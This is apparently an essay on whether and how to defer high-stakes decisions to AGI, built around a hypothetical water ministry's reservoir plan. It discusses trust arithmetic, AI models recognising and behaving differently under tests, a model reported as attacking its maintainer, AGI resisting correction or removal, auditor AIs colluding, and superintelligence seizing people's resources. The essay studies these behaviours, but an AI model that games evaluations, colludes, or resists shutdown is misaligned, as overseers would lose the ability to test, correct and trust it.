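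The ministry has one advantage over the theologian, which is that it can set conditions. It could announce that it will treat any unexplained killing as proof of bad goals and switch the system off. An AGI with good goals would then have a strong reason not to open the dam, so opening it would again be good evidence of bad goals. However, the rule would occasionally forbid an act that was for the best.

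### How much trust deference needs

The amount of trust needed depends on what officials could gain and lose. Suppose deferring to the AGI on a decision gains 10 if it is trustworthy and costs 1,000 if it isn't, while the ministry's own judgement gives 4. If p is the probability that the AGI is trustworthy, deferring is better when

10p − 1,000(1 − p) > 4

which means that p must exceed 1,004/1,010, or about 99.4%. An AGI that is right far more often than the ministry can therefore still be a bad one to follow. Compared with using their own judgement, officials stand to gain 6 and to lose 1,004, so they need odds better than 167 to 1.

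The ministry could seek this confidence by testing the AGI on many decisions. Suppose the AGI deserves trust on exactly 99.4% of them. Its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is 0.994ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 498 trials. So a perfect record over about 500 trials would support the required 99.4% with 95% confidence. If the AGI failed once, the ministry would need about 800 trials in all.

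The trials would have to resemble the decisions that matter. Five hundred versions of one dilemma with the names changed would provide little more evidence than a single trial. Assessing a decision about a forty-year plan would take forty years. If officials excused every apparent failure by assuming the AGI had reasons they could not see, no result could count against it.

Independence breaks down if the AGI can recognise tests. Suppose officials start out 90% sure that it is trustworthy, and an untrustworthy AGI would misbehave in 1% of the trials it mistook for real situations. If it never recognised a trial, 291 passes in a row would reach the threshold. If it recognised 99 trials in 100 and behaved well in those, officials would need about 29,000 passes. If it recognised every trial, officials would still be only 90% sure after a million passes. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave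 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this set of experiments because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation.

Reducing the possible loss helps much more than extra testing. If the ministry could refill the reservoirs and let the villagers return after a mistake, reducing the loss from misplaced trust from 1,000 to 50, it would need only 90% confidence. A perfect record over 29 trials would support that. Officials could start with decisions they can undo, although this would not show them how the AGI would behave once they could no longer undo its mistakes.

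The figures also depend on how well people would do on their own. If the ministry's own judgement led to a disaster worth −500, deferring would be better at anything above 49.5%. People who want to hand decisions to AI often believe that humans would decide very badly.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI in 2026

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be wiser and more virtuous than people and could keep up with very rapid technological change. In the blogger's view, these AIs should revise their values in response to moral argument instead of preserving the values people hold now.

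Much of the case for deferring rests on how easily a civilisation could miss most of what is valuable. Totalists about population ethics want the greatest total well-being, while critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if that life is good enough. The best future by totalist standards might contain vast numbers of barely happy lives, which critical-level theorists could regard as bad. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would find the right theory by themselves, or act on it if an AI told them what it was, but thinks reflective AIs would probably bring about a nearly ideal world if moral realism is true, and a good compromise between reasonable theories if it isn't. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of the ideal, and that a world in which people rely on their own judgement is worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

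On these guesses, if the ideal is worth 100, muddling through is worth at most 1. If a failed handover were worth nothing, handing over would be better at any chance of success above 1%. If failure were as bad as the ideal is good, the chance would have to exceed 50.5%, and if it were ten times as bad, 91%. The case for handing over therefore depends on how bad a failure could be, even for readers who share this low opinion of human decisions. The potential harm is large too, because an AI that adopted the wrong theory of population could fill the universe with lives that should never have existed.

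Bentham's Bulldog proposes a handover only after the AIs have shown strong evidence of good motives, skill at philosophy, stable preferences and a willingness to keep revising their values. They should also have done well on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and people should have spent a period making major decisions in consultation with them. These conditions are sensible, but good motives are the hardest to verify. Bentham's Bulldog already considers AIs nicer than people, partly because models give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people would. But Mythos 5 also gave reasonable answers while it was attacking the maintainer, so such answers don't establish good motives.

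In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies publicly discussed the question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

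Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people should have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accused rival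 executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Those remarks and the denial are mostly compatible if "turning over" life-critical cases means giving AI particular tasks. Supporters often point to self-driving cars, where people can count accidents over millions of journeys and withdraw a bad system. Those counts are the kind of evidence the trust calculation requires. Amodei's 2024 essay describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps using standards derived from human values.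 This remark is harder to classify because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

The reservoir plan also has parts on both sides of Amodei's line. Forecasting the famine is a task, while deciding that forty thousand people must lose their homes is an act of government. Being the better judge of that decision would not by itself give an AGI the right to make it. But if the AGI writes the plan, the minister can't follow the reasons, and ministers have approved every such plan for twenty years, the minister's signature on the order may no longer reflect any human judgement about whether those people should lose their homes.

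## What unequal parties owe each other, and who may decide

If the minister signs whatever the AGI recommends, the villagers on the river plain are at the AGI's mercy. The AGI might owe them something even if it had no right to rule them, much as an occupying army owes its prisoners food though it has no right to govern their country.

### Hume's weak creatures

In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 work on morals, Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist, or make anyone suffer for provoking them. He thought that people would be bound by common humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures could have no rights or property, and would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

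An AGI much more capable than humans could put humanity in the position of the weaker creatures Hume describes. On his account, an AGI that took villagers' homes should be kind to them, perhaps by moving them in summer and keeping families together, but taking the homes would not be an injustice.

Hume reached this conclusion because he thought justice exists only where it is useful. People don't need property rights in air, which is plentiful, and they wouldn't need any property rights if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. When goods are desperately scarce, as after a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever keeps them alive. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are fairly scarce and people are fairly selfish. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice, and Hume's story of the weak creatures adds another condition, rough equality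 of power.

Hume also thought governments could justly open private granaries in a shortage without the owners' consent. A defender of the reservoir plan could argue that the same reasoning allows a state to take a valley to prevent a famine. But everyone can see a shortage that is already happening, while the ministry's only evidence of this one is the AGI's forecast that the markets will be empty in forty years.

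Hume's next paragraph describes a real case like that of the weak creatures. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them as towards animals, and so to abandon justice and even humanity. Hume took the superiority for granted, but he seems to have thought the conclusion was mistaken. The Europeans had decided for themselves who was too weak to have rights, and they gained a continent by doing so. An AGI that wanted the valley would also be judging a case in which it stood to gain.

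*Hume on Resentment* points out that the weak creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status, but have no part in making the rules of justice and don't benefit from them. They can rely only on other people's kindness, and Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that this is not enough. On Zagorac's reading, Hume's "humanity" extends to every being that can feel, but people mostly act on it for their family and friends. Helping a stranger is admirable, but it isn't vicious not to. Hume does think the rich have a duty to help people in need, and an AGI with enormous resources might count as rich.

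Kindness could be an even weaker safeguard with an AGI. In Hume's theory, kindness depends on sympathy, by which one creature comes to share another's feelings, and nobody knows whether an AGI would have anything like that. But an AGI's kindness wouldn't necessarily be as narrow as ours, and developers might manage to train it to care about strangers more steadily than people do.

### Mutual advantage or moral status

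Some modern theories have the same difficulty as Hume's. Contractarians hold that morality consists of the kinds of cooperation that benefit self-interested agents. If an AGI would gain more by using the villagers' valley itself than by trading with them, a contractarian can give it no reason to leave them alone. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, reports the common objection that such theories can't give proper moral status to children, disabled people, future generations or animals. If a superintelligence existed, the same objection might apply to every human.

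Contractualists, by contrast, start from the equal moral status of persons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They ask which rules one could justify to each person, however little that person can offer in return. The encyclopedia's entry on contractarianism gives John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon as the leading examples. But Stark notes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls also accepted Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability. This condition seems to exclude people who depend on others because of a disability, and would presumably exclude the villagers as well.

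Dropping that condition would protect the villagers if moral status has a threshold above which everyone counts equally. A brilliant surgeon's claim not to be evicted is no stronger than her slowest patient's, and an AGI a thousand times abler than both would have no stronger claim either. If status comes in degrees, the AGI might outrank everyone. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) expects that a sentient superintelligence would give fewer rights and resources to less sentient beings. Van Belle calls the confidence ratings for such predictions subjective and says no empirical evidence supports them.

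Gewirth argues that consistent agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being. If this is right, the duty comes from agency itself and holds however unequal the agents' power is. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposes turning this argument into a machine-checked proof that any reasoning AGI would have to accept. Even if the proof succeeded, it would protect humans only if the AGI recognised them as agents. Kornai observes that few people hesitate to use earthworms as bait, and that many thought of goldfish as little machines because of a myth that goldfish forget everything within three seconds. An AGI might view people in a similar way if their plans seemed very short to it.

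Unlike goldfish, humans can at least argue their case. The villagers can tell the AGI what they are planning and how the move would ruin their plans. The AGI would need a stricter definition of agency to deny that they are agents, and a more capable AI could later use an even stricter one to deny that the AGI is an agent.

Van Belle proposes a principle called "recurprocity", under which a superintelligence treats humans as it hopes its own abler successors will treat it. This hope makes sense only if those successors will reward kindness to the weak. A superintelligence that knew it would never have an abler successor would not have this reason to be kind. Its predecessor, foreseeing this, couldn't count on a reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier predecessor, back to humans. The principle therefore works best on an AI that never knows whether it is the last in the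 line.

### If the AGI is a person too

Humans might also have duties to AI. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, considers AI systems whose moral psychology resembles ours. They would plausibly be conscious and have interests, which would entitle them to much the same consideration as people. They would also share people's selfishness and weakness of will, but have far greater abilities. Arvan's "new control problem" is how to ensure that neither side dominates the other.

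Artificial general intelligences may be tempted to take over if nothing restrains them. But if humans build in kill switches and limits on behaviour, they will hold other persons at their mercy and will probably abuse that power. Training the systems not to object would make this worse, because it would control what they could think.

Rawls's circumstances of justice include similar needs, similar limits of knowledge, and powers similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. Arvan doubts that humans and far abler AI systems could meet these conditions, and thinks that without them even minimal justice may be unachievable. On Hume's view, a superintelligence that seized the valley would be unkind but not unjust. Arvan would call the seizure unjust, but thinks the superintelligence would have no motive to stop.

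Arvan discusses four remedies and finds a serious problem with each. Implants could make humans and AI systems treat each other fairly, but most people would refuse them, and correcting some moral failings can magnify others. For example, a person cured of selfishness might become a zealot who would sacrifice millions for a cause. Society could limit the AI systems' intelligence or confine them, but then it would be deciding what abilities another person may have. Enhancing humans to keep up might start an arms race. Society could also watch the AI systems constantly, but people would resent being watched that way themselves.

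The argument is strongest for AI systems with human motives. An AGI with no desire for power might treat people justly even if they couldn't stop it from mistreating them. Arvan replies that less human designs have their own dangers. For example, an AI that satisfied all human preferences except those that cause severe distress might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending a screaming child to its room. This is a good objection to crude rules, but it doesn't show that only a balance of power could make an AGI behave well.

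### Shepherds and tax collectors

Humans have long ruled animals with weaker minds. They spoil dogs, eat pigs and experiment on mice under ethical regulations. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) uses this mixture of care and use as a model of how a superintelligence might treat less capable agents. The paper's "Shepherd Test" looks at whether an AI cares for weaker agents, controls them, uses them for its own ends and can justify what it does.

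One suggested trial places a household robot in a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs. Researchers would watch whether it helps the others, restricts them or lets the pet's battery run down.

To pass Bouneffouf and colleagues' test, an AI must score well above 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1, for using weaker agents, controlling them and protecting itself. It needs only a "bounded" amount of care. A farmer who is fond of his pigs and slaughters them would pass, but someone who runs an animal sanctuary and never profits from it would fail. They also write that an AI that passed would recognise the danger of domesticating humans and avoid it, but the scoring doesn't require this. The test might identify an AI that is able to dominate people, but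 passing it would be a poor reason to put that AI in charge of them.

A farmer feeds pigs because fat pigs are worth more than starved ones. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans could have a similar reason for restraint. In Thompson's model, the superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If a government can punish theft, and doing so costs less than tolerating it, the superintelligence buys the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then removes people's protections from the model one at a time.

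Suppose no government can punish the superintelligence, but it has equally strong rivals. People can then move their production to whichever rival takes least, so each takes less than it could. If the rivals collude or people can't leave, a single superintelligence still has an interest in what people will produce next year. Let S be what it gains by seizing everything now, and s what it can seize in each later year, once people have little reason to produce. Let T be what it can take every year while leaving them enough to carry on. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1, and a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain today. It takes only T each year if

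T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ must be at least 60/90, or two thirds. A superintelligence at least that patient takes only part of what people make each year.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. But it may expect humans or rivals to replace it, which would make it less patient. If its discount factor δ would otherwise be 0.95 and it has a 60% chance of surviving each year whatever it does, its effective δ is 0.57, and it seizes everything immediately. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers recommend, could backfire because it also lowers δ.

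If a superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, people can still bargain with goods they haven't yet produced, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. They can produce just enough to live on and offer more only for payment in advance. This works if they act together and the superintelligence can't force them to work. Thompson also considers enslavement, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education whenever these raised output.

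According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail. The model also assumes that T is larger than s, meaning that the superintelligence gains more from taxing people than from using their resources without them. If it could put machines on their land and earn 50 a year, taking everything would bring it more now and in every later year, so no amount of patience would protect the people.

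Thompson answers that a superintelligence would do better to spend its effort on harder problems and leave the mining to humans. This shows that people would have useful work to do, but not that the work would be worth the land, water and food they need. Farmers who bought tractors didn't keep all their horses just because horses were still relatively good at some tasks. Likewise, an acquisitive AGI might find the forty thousand villagers useful but still prefer to have their plain.

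### A ruler that citizens cannot follow

Under Thompson's patient superintelligence, people keep 60% of their zinc but have no say in how much they keep. Rost asks whether an AI far more capable than people could rule in a way that gives them a proper say. Rost thinks theorists of government have never had to ask this because rulers and ruled have always had roughly comparable minds.

Rost deliberately chooses a mild test case, in which a superintelligence has one limited job under a constitution, such as checking whether states are keeping a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers, can overrule or dissolve the superintelligence, and must renew its mandate at intervals. It sincerely tries to do its job, so any failures don't come from bad goals. Rost applies six tests, first to existing institutions and then to this one.

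| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens accept the grounds of its power? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Structural failure, needing new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix |
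| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | European Commission | Structural failure, needing new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | EU scrutiny by national parliaments | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

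A structural failure is one that follows from the gap in ability, no matter how engineers build the system. Rost finds four structural failures, and holds that failing any one of the six tests is enough to reject a proposal. This standard is strict, since no existing institution passes all six perfectly.

The legitimacy test draws on Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must therefore offer "public reasons", which citizens can understand and assess. Few people read a judge's 200-page opinion, but anyone diligent enough could follow it. If the AGI's reasons for emptying the valley exceed human understanding, the villagers could not follow them however hard they tried.

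A defender of the AGI could reply that Rawls's requirement applies to the constitution, not to every decision made under it. The ministry might give public reasons for relying on the AGI, such as its record of predicting floods. Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority allows for this, because it holds that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have good reason to do. A patient can accept a doctor's authority on this basis without understanding pharmacology.

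But people must be able to judge whether following the authority helps. Rost sees two obstacles. An AGI that ran the water system for decades would change the region so much that nobody could say how the region would have fared without it. The AGI could also influence the measures people use to judge it. If the ministry counted households with dry taps, the AGI could improve the figure by moving people out of dry districts. Officials would notice that trick, but only a superintelligence might notice a subtler one. Rost therefore suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the results. This would allow the rule for water use that the ministry could try in fifty towns, but exclude the forty-year plan.

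Good results might not be enough to establish a right to rule. Inferring that right from them would be what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. Later research found that the Wisconsin sentencing software predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers did. Even if it had outperformed every judge, that alone would not have given it the right to decide who goes to prison.

However, many objections to rule by the wise assume that the wise are human. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of guardians could have the knowledge and virtue the job demands. Hume thought that an infinitely intelligent ruler might sensibly give the most property to the most virtuous, case by case, but that people who tried this would ruin society, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. These arguments lose much of their force against a superintelligence that could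 judge merit. Estlund's argument does not, because it grants the ruler's superior knowledge from the start.

### Benevolent domination

Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. Another party dominates you if it can interfere in your life in ways you don't control, even if it never does. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. So an AGI that always asked the villagers before acting would still dominate them if they had no effective way to stop it.

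When an existing institution dominates people, the usual remedy is to reform it. The European Commission is unelected, but member states, the European Parliament and the courts can block or overturn many of its decisions. Critics think there is still too little political contest over what it does. Rost argues that there is nothing to reform when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

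This inference from greater ability to power is too quick. An AGI that could only print reports, in a ministry whose staff operated every sluice gate by hand, might be far cleverer than the staff but unable to move any water itself. It could still dominate people through what it persuaded the staff to do. But an AGI's capacity for interference depends on what people connect it to as well as on its intelligence, and institutions can control some of those connections.

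### Checks that fail together

Central banks show how oversight normally works. They publish minutes, their governors testify before legislatures, and politicians choose each new governor. One safeguard can make up for a weakness in another. If a governor explains decisions very badly, legislators can still see that inflation is at 8% when the target is 2%, and appoint someone else.

With a superintelligence, all three safeguards depend on people being able to judge the system independently. Its records help only people who can interpret them, and its testimony helps only people who can evaluate it. Sanctions work only if it can't evade them, and replacing the governor has no obvious equivalent. Rost finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together because they all depend on this same ability.

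Institutions that make independent mistakes can miss far fewer abuses than institutions that rely on the same experts. Suppose a legislature, a court and the press each miss a serious abuse one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 125 (0.2³). If they all depend on the same experts to understand what happened, and the experts miss it one time in five, then all three miss it one time in five, and the country is no better protected than if it had only one of them.

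Correction raises a different difficulty, because people may be unable to force a superintelligence to accept it. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to save the existing constitution. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The people around him expected him to go and could make him regret staying. A superintelligence might accept correction because it wanted to, but making sure that it wants to is the original problem of giving it good goals. Its design might make evasion impossible, but nobody has shown how to build such a design for so capable a system. Rost leaves open the possibility that it might also decide for itself that accepting correction is the best way to keep people's trust.

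Limits on its job would be hard to maintain even if it never tried to exceed them. If it managed the reservoirs well, parliament might vote to put it in charge of irrigation, then farming, then housing. It might act outside its mandate in a flood so successfully that everyone approved afterwards. The boundary of a water mandate is also vague from the start, since water affects almost everything.

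The EU's experience suggests how weak a formal limit can be. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks that a proposed law belongs at national level, the Commission must review it, but may still go ahead. Twelve parliaments reached the threshold for the first time in 2012, over a proposal on the right to take collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among the member governments.

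### How much depends on the assumptions

Rost acknowledges the objection that democratic theory was bound to reject a ruler defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between ordinary cases, but the objection is about the extreme case. Rost also defines radical asymmetry by the failure of oversight, so the finding that oversight fails there is partly true by definition. The more informative findings are that several checks share one foundation, and that some failures call for better institutions and others for new theory.

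The count of four also depends on Rost's expectation that a superintelligence's reasoning would be incomprehensible. If the reasoning were only opaque, better tools could make it readable, and Rost accepts that the failure of legitimacy would then no longer be structural.

The test case also contains only one superintelligence, with no other AI to examine it on people's behalf. Rost concedes that several systems with different goals might check one another, and suggests that any workable proposal would need several such systems. Suppose a second AI, from another developer, audits the reservoir plan. A hydrologist can't check every inference in time, but if the auditor reports that inference 6,204,117 counts the same rainfall twice, she can check that in an afternoon without having to trust the auditor. She would still have to trust it if it found no errors.

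A second AI auditing the first might find nothing because the two are colluding, or because similar training gave them the same blind spots. Suppose the auditor finds 90% of serious flaws when it works properly, but there is a 30% chance that one of these problems makes it miss them all. It then catches 63% overall. Adding more auditors can't raise this above 70% if the same problem would affect all of them. Using auditors from different developers and rewarding them for finding confirmed errors could reduce the 30%, though nobody knows by how much when the systems are more capable than the people setting the terms.

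Audits would do more for accountability than for freedom. An AI advocate could help the villagers contest the plan, just as a lawyer helps a defendant who knows no law. But if their safety depended on rivalry between superintelligences, they would be safe only while the rivalry lasted. Divisions among the strong may also win the weak some favours without giving them rights. Hume claimed that women, though weaker than men, could commonly break up men's alliance against them and share in all the privileges of society, but in the Britain of his time a married woman generally couldn't own property in her own name.

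### Who answers for harm that nobody foresaw

Suppose the ministry carries out the plan. Ten years later, two thousand people in the new settlement fall ill because drilling has released arsenic into the wells through a chemical process no geologist knew about. The AGI chose the site and gave no warning.

As Arvan explains, philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they had control over it and were aware of its moral implications. The minister could have refused to sign, but didn't know about the arsenic. The developers built the AGI, but they didn't choose the valley or know about the wells. The AGI chose the valley and may have known about the wells, but it may not be something anyone can sensibly blame. When nobody meets both conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

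Kornai notes that the inventor of freon, one of the CFC refrigerants, could not have foreseen all the effects of releasing it. Most people would excuse the inventor. The minister's excuse is weaker. Although the arsenic was unforeseeable, the minister knew that no human understood the plan, and anyone could have predicted that such a plan might go wrong unexpectedly. The minister can therefore deserve blame for taking that risk carelessly, for instance by moving everyone at once instead of first settling one village and testing its wells for a few years. A minister who took every reasonable precaution, and had good grounds to fear the famine, would deserve much less blame.

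Earlier ministers may deserve some of the blame. If they let the hydrologists retire without replacing them, the current minister may have had no real alternative to following the AGI's advice.

Whether to blame the AGI depends partly on what blame is for. Arvan describes a forward-looking view in which blaming an agent makes sense if it encourages better choices in future. An AGI that learned from criticism could meet that condition even without free will. Arvan also cites research in which people readily called the acts of simple AI systems wrong but tended to reserve blame for systems able to understand other minds. Punishment is harder to apply. Deleting one copy of a system that has ten thousand others may not harm the system. And if the AGI alone understood the chemistry, no one could check its claim that it hadn't known.

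The victims need treatment and money whether or not anyone is to blame. Many legal systems already make owners of dangerous animals pay for the damage the animals do, however careful the owners were. A government could make the AGI's developer or the ministry liable in the same way. The developer may no longer exist when the harm appears, so it would have to pay into a fund in advance. At 3% interest, about 61 million set aside today would grow to 200 million in forty years, enough to give two thousand people 100,000 each. Nobody can calculate the right amount for an unforeseen harm. The sick villagers would also want to know why it happened, and the fund could pay them all before any human could explain it.

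## Decisions about AGI made before it exists

A compensation fund can pay the sick villagers, but they fell ill only because some people decided to build an AGI and others later decided to rely on it. People have to decide whether to build the first AGI without an AGI to consult, and if step 1 of the argument is right, human foresight is too limited for that decision. But people still have the power to make it, which they may not have later.

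### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The effects of a new technology are hard to know early because the technology keeps changing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they become evident only once companies have turned the technology into products, sold them widely and made them part of the economy. By the time chemists suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer, refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out, so late control was expensive but possible. Late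 control of an AGI might not be possible, because the AGI could act to prevent its own removal.

Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. Genus and Stirling describe several ways to do this, such as keeping a range of technical options open, choosing systems that still work when someone makes a mistake, and relying on many small units instead of a few large ones. The water ministry could use separate systems from different suppliers in ten river basins, and keep staff in each who can run the sluices by hand. This would cost far more than a single system, and in most years the extra money would seem wasted.

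The advice is easier to apply to using an AGI than to creating one. A ministry can cancel a contract to use an AGI, but once a company has shown how to build one, others can try to copy it even if the company switches its own system off. A decision not to build one this year is easier to reverse, provided nobody else builds one first.

### Anticipating hazards

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends identifying a technology's ethical problems before harm appears and using that knowledge to shape the technology. He thinks this is most useful when the technology is advancing quickly, discoveries could soon reach all of society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them.

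Lazar thinks AI meets all four. The means of influence are unusually direct, because developers can design an AI system's behaviour, whereas an ethicist who studies cloning can do little more than advise on whether to permit it. The speed condition is the most contested. Lazar points out that Google's founders took about five years to bring their search research to hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, research on predicting which links people would click could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months.

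The usual objection to this kind of ethics is that people are bad at predicting the future. Some writers expected fake text and images to destroy democracy, or the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers, but what happened was more complicated. Lazar's answer is to replace overall predictions with conditional ones about particular hazards. Instead of predicting that AI agents will give a few companies control of the economy, one can predict that if large platform companies deploy capable agents, this will tend to concentrate power further, though other forces might push the other way. Letting the ministry's hydrologists retire without successors is a hazard of this kind, and people can recognize it without knowing what the AGI will recommend.

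It is hard to measure how well such warnings work, because a successful one can look like a false alarm. Lazar's example is machine learning that discriminates against minorities. The harm so far has been smaller than the research might have led people to fear, and Lazar credits the researchers who exposed the biases early and proposed remedies. This may be right, but the harm would also have been small if the researchers had exaggerated the danger. Lazar's best evidence is that companies improved particular systems, such as those for recognising faces, after researchers found faults in them.

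Lazar limits the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and institutions. The hard case is transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has unprecedented abilities that people can't anticipate in detail. He suggests three ways to study it.

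The most cautious approach is to examine what AGI's would-be builders say they want. If a company promises a safe superintelligence but hasn't considered how the public would control it, one can object to the plan without predicting anything else. A bolder approach is to ask which assumptions of existing theories AGI would undermine, as Rost does for theories of government. For example, "one person, one vote" assumes that voters can't copy themselves, but a software agent might be able to do so before an election. The most ambitious approach is to develop a moral or political theory for a world with AGI, including how society would get there.

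Lazar thinks the value of this effort depends on whether transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does now when it arrives. He answers yes to both. He sees a real chance of such AI within a decade, probably from the companies that lead the field now, so he thinks people can already influence its development. If it came from a quite different kind of machine, or if a war or an earlier wave of automation had transformed society first, it would be too hard to anticipate and the effort would mostly be wasted.

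Similarity in design may give people less foresight than Lazar hopes. He expects future systems to resemble today's at least as closely as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 resembles GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, and someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly would have struggled to predict what R1 could do. Knowing a system's design helps people influence it more than it helps them foresee its effects. The rest of the world is more likely to resemble today's if transformative AI arrives soon, since society will have had less time to change. People would then see the hazards more clearly but have less time to address them.

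### What waiting can teach

Lazar considers the objection that it would be better to gather evidence first and decide later. The value of this advice depends on what people would learn while waiting. Suppose building an AGI is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, and waiting loses 2, perhaps because people die of diseases the AGI would have cured.

| Choice | If the AGI would be good | If it would be bad | Average |
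|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice if people learn the truth, because they can then avoid building a bad AGI. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble and have lost 2 by waiting. Waiting is worth 3q on average, where q is the chance of learning the truth, so it beats building now only when q is more than two thirds.

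Economists use the same reasoning about business investments. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies that are considering AI, notes that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected value before it makes an irreversible investment with uncertain returns. The paper distinguishes waiting from running a limited trial. A firm that only waits can watch the technology improve, but it has to run a trial, at some cost, to learn how the technology would work in its own offices. In the AGI example, a trial that costs only 1 and has a 60% chance of revealing the truth would be worth 2.8, while waiting with the same chance of learning the truth would be worth only 1.8. But a trial makes sense only if a failure can't do much damage, and an AGI would have to be built before it could be tried.

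The cognitive and practical asymmetries make waiting both more important and less informative. If people couldn't undo what a bad AGI did, the outcome might be worth −60 instead of −6. Building now would then be worth −25, and nobody should do it without learning more. Waiting would beat giving up on AGI if the chance of learning the truth were above 40%, so less learning is enough to justify the delay. However, people might learn very little about a mind they can't follow and that may recognise their tests, and a few more years of thought might not resolve their cluelessness about its effects over a century.

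Many arguments for delaying AGI assume that we will use the extra time to learn how to make it safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build AGI, assumes that time spent on safety research always makes a safe AGI more likely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the pace of this learning as unknown and asks how fast it would have to be. In Gan's scenario, a leading company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. It can delay for 12 months before a rival might overtake it, for a total of 30 months.

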